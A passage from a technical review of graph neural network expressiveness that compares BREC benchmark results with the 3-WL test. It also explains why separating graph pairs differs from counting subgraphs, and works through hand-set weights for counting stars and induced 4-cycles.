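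The scores are each network's best result from ten random seeds, so they show what it can do in a good run rather than how it usually performs.

### PPGN and the 3-WL test

PPGN has the power of 3-WL, so when it fails to separate a pair that 3-WL separates, it isn't using all the power its architecture has. The table gives the number of pairs separated. 3-WL also bounds the power of FloydNet, PPGT and EPNN.

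| Test or network | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL test | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| FloydNet | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| EPNN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 215 |
| PPGT without sine features | 60 | 50 | 100 | 8 | 218 |
| PPGT | 60 | 50 | 100 | 24 | 234 |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
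| Message passing, random labels | 28 | 50 | 83 | 0 | 161 |
| Message passing, random labels and SIRI | 40 | 100 | 85 | 1 | 226 |

PPGN matches 3-WL exactly on the first three groups, so the 37 pairs that 3-WL separates and PPGN misses are all CFI pairs. Wang and Zhang link these misses to the size of the CFI graphs, where information has to travel further. 3-WL needed four or five rounds to separate 53 of its 270 pairs. PPGN's five layers gave it about as many steps as it needed, but it had to preserve very small differences through all of them.

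Networks of this kind can separate the missing pairs. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) describe a network that also stores a vector for every ordered pair of nodes, and updates the vector for $(i,k)$ by attending over the vectors for $(i,j)$ and $(j,k)$ for every intermediate node $j$. They prove that it is no more powerful than 3-WL. On BREC, using 32 layers, only two numbers per pair of nodes and double-precision arithmetic, it separated exactly the pairs that 3-WL separates. Because it differs from PPGN in several ways, the result doesn't show which difference let it separate the CFI pairs.

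*Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (Ma, Pal and colleagues, 2025) tests one such change on its own. Its network, PPGT, is a transformer in which every node attends to every other, and its input includes the probabilities that random walks lead from one node to another. Adding sines and cosines of these probabilities raised the number of CFI pairs the network separated from 8 to 24. These add no new information, but they magnify small differences that the network otherwise tends to smooth over.

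More theoretical power did not guarantee a better score either. EPNN passes messages between all pairs of nodes and labels each pair with information from eigenvalues and eigenvectors. *On the Expressive Power of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and Maron, 2024) proves that EPNN is weaker than 3-WL but at least as powerful as networks that use any of the common spectral distances between nodes. Yet EPNN separated fewer pairs of graphs than PPGT.

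CFI pairs were still hard to separate in 2026 for networks that add structural features to message passing. In *CLEARMIND* (2026), GIN with features based on electrical resistance between nodes separated 70% of all pairs but only 33 CFI pairs. GIN without these features separated no pairs. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports 3 to 6 CFI pairs separated with similar features that take less computation.

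### Why separating pairs is not counting

BREC shows that a network may not use all its expressive power, but a high score doesn't show that the network has learned to count, because much of the score doesn't depend on training. PPGN separated 212 pairs with random weights and 233 after training, and I²-GNN separated 267 with random weights and 281 after training. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* (Yang, 2026) runs 3-WL on a graph's edges instead of its nodes, which separates 359 pairs. An untrained network built on the same procedure gave the same result on every pair. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) also reports BREC results for a method with random weights.

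Training a separate network for each pair of graphs tests only the weakest of the four meanings of "this network can count", that some network in the family gives the two graphs different outputs. It doesn't test each network on unseen graphs or require it to predict a correct count.

The graphs also do little to test whether a network can count small patterns. Wang and Zhang gave every node the exact induced counts of all connected patterns with up to three nodes, then ran colour refinement, which separated 105 pairs. With patterns of up to four nodes it separated 243, but none of the CFI pairs. A network could therefore count all these patterns perfectly and still separate no CFI pair, so PPGN's shortfall on that group is not evidence that it has trouble learning to count triangles.

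Jin and colleagues give two graphs that colour refinement cannot separate and that each contain two 5-cycles. A network that outputs "two" for both has counted correctly without separating them, and one that does separate them may have detected some other difference.

### A sequence of tests

Finding out why a trained network miscounts takes a combination of tests. The average error alone doesn't even show how often the network is wrong. An average error of 0.1 triangles could come from a network whose predictions all round to the right count, or from one that is off by two triangles on one graph in twenty and exact on the rest.

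The table puts the tests in a useful order, starting with those that require no training.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does a theorem say that two graphs with different counts always get the same output? | The network cannot count the pattern on all graphs | Another pair may still prove that it cannot |
| Do weights set by hand give exact counts? | The network can count, at least on graphs of the tested size | The right construction may be missing |
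| Does the training error reach zero as the network gets wider? | The network can fit these graphs, by counting or by memorising them | It lacks the power, or training is stuck |
| Does the test error keep falling as the training set grows? | It had too few examples | It lacks the power or the width, or training is stuck |
| Do some random seeds succeed where others fail? | The network can do the task, and training is unreliable | Every run may share the same limit or the same problem in training |
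| Does it beat a model that sees only the degrees? | It uses other information about the graph | Nothing shows that it detects the pattern |
| Does refitting the last layers on new graphs remove the error? | The earlier layers keep the information, and the last step was wrong | The information is missing or hard to extract |
| Do the counts stay exact when edges, density and size change? | It has learned a rule that holds over the tested range | If it can count, it has learned a different rule |

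The first test is to run the actual network on the two graphs. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the theorem doesn't apply to this implementation, for example because the numbering of the nodes affects the result. Training the network on just these two graphs also helps. A network that could separate them would normally memorise both answers quickly, so if the loss never falls below the best value possible with the same answer for both graphs, that is a clear sign that the network cannot separate them.

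Zero training error alone is weak evidence that a network can count. Message passing with random labels fitted its training graphs perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones. Training error is most informative alongside a plot of test error against training-set size. When Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet to count patterns in whole graphs, its training error quickly reached zero while its test error stayed between 0.005 and 0.01. With a larger training set of 50,000 graphs, the test error fell almost to zero, so the earlier error came from too few examples rather than a lack of expressive power.

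The degree test needs care with patterns such as stars, whose counts depend only on the degrees. A model given only the degrees can count these patterns exactly, so a network should match its accuracy.

### GIN on triangles in regular graphs

A network cannot count a subgraph if it must give the same output for two graphs that contain different numbers of it. Yang's paper includes such a pair for networks that distinguish graphs no better than colour refinement does. Both graphs have six nodes, each with three neighbours. The triangular prism consists of two triangles with their corresponding corners joined. In $K_{3,3}$, the nodes form two groups of three, and every node is joined to all three nodes of the other group. The prism has two triangles and $K_{3,3}$ has none, but colour refinement gives all twelve nodes the same colour.

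As with the two triangles and the hexagon, GIN can do no better than answer 1 for both graphs.

The other tests give the same result. In large random 3-regular graphs, the number of triangles roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $4/3$. If all the graphs have the same size, GIN can only predict this average, so its root-mean-square error stays near 1.15 triangles regardless of the network's width, the number of training graphs or the random seed. A model that sees only the degrees does equally well, and refitting the last layers cannot help because every node has the same vector. This fits the chance-level accuracy that Pellizzoni and colleagues found on whole 3-regular graphs without labels.

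The diagnosis applies only to graphs like these. On the thinned regular graphs of Chen and colleagues, part of GIN's triangle error came from training.

### 2-IGN on stars

2-IGN can count stars, and the weights are easy to write down. It adds up each row of the adjacency matrix to get the degree $d$ of each node. The number of 3-edge stars centred on a node with at most nine neighbours is

$$\binom{d}{3} = \sum_{j=2}^{8} (j-1)\,\max(0,\ d-j).$$

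The sum $\sum_{j=2}^{8} (j-1)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-j)$ uses seven ReLU units to count the three-edge stars centred on a node with $d$ neighbours. For $d = 5$, the nonzero terms are $3 + 4 + 3 = 10$, which is correct. Adding the results over all nodes gives the exact count for every graph with ten nodes, since no node has more than nine neighbours. For a node with ten neighbours, the same weights give 112 instead of 120, so larger graphs need more units.

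These weights count exactly, and the best of the five trained copies came close on random graphs, so a lack of expressive power cannot explain the bad runs.

The cause of failure in those runs is less clear, because their training errors are unknown. If the errors were high, gradient descent got stuck or stopped too early, and if they were low, the network fitted the 1,500 training graphs with a rule that fails on others. Another test is to start training from the hand-set weights. If the network stays there, the problem lies in reaching the solution from a random start.

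### I²-GNN on 4-cycles after edge changes

I²-GNN had the highest BREC score of the 16 networks that Wang and Zhang tested, and Huang and colleagues proved that it can count 4-cycles. But trained copies often miscounted induced 4-cycles in graphs they had counted correctly before Campi and colleagues changed a few well-chosen edges.

Setting the weights by hand shows how small a network would be enough. For every edge $i$–$j$, I²-GNN works on a copy of the neighbourhood in which both nodes carry a mark. In the first round of messages, every other node finds out whether it is adjacent to $i$ and whether it is adjacent to $j$. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the nodes adjacent to $i$ but not $j$, and $X_{ij}$ the nodes adjacent to $j$ but not $i$, leaving out $i$ and $j$ themselves. In the second round, every node in $Y_{ij}$ counts its neighbours in $X_{ij}$. Each such neighbour completes an induced 4-cycle,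 so

$$\text{induced 4-cycles} = \frac18 \sum_{(i,j)}\ \sum_{u \in Y_{ij}} |N(u) \cap X_{ij}|.$$

The outer sum runs over ordered pairs of adjacent nodes, and each 4-cycle contains eight such pairs. In graphs of 30 nodes, a single ReLU unit can restrict the sum to nodes in $Y_{ij}$ by computing $\max(0,\ c_u - 30(1-y_u))$, where $c_u$ is the number of neighbours in $X_{ij}$ and $y_u$ is 1 for nodes in $Y_{ij}$ and 0 otherwise. The calculation needs only a few numbers per node, so the size of the trained networks was probably not the obstacle.

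A network using the rule above would have passed the edge-change test. The trained networks had instead learned something that agrees with that rule on most ordinary graphs, and what they learned varied between seeds.

Refitting the last layers removed most of I²-GNN's error on denser graphs. Campi and colleagues did not try this on the graphs with a few changed edges, so it is still unknown which part of the network causes the errors there.

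### Results that remain ambiguous

High training error is hardest to interpret when no one has a theorem or a hand-made solution for the network. Random weights offer a partial check, because if they give two graphs clearly different outputs, the architecture can separate them. Equal outputs are much weaker evidence that it can't. DS-GNN, a subgraph network, separated only 80 BREC pairs with random weights but 222 after training.

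PPGN's miscounts of induced 4-cycles could also come from either its limited power or its training. One could check by running 3-WL on the experiment's graphs. *Scalable Message-Passing Quantum Graph Neural Networks in the Weisfeiler-Leman Hierarchy* (2026) does something similar, running exact WL tests on 219 small BREC pairs to establish what theory allows before it reports results for trained networks. If 3-WL gave a miscounted graph the same colours as a graph with a different number of induced 4-cycles, PPGN could not have been right on both. If 3-WL separated every miscounted graph from all the graphs with different counts, some PPGN could in principle have counted all of them correctly, and the errors would come from training or from the size of the network.
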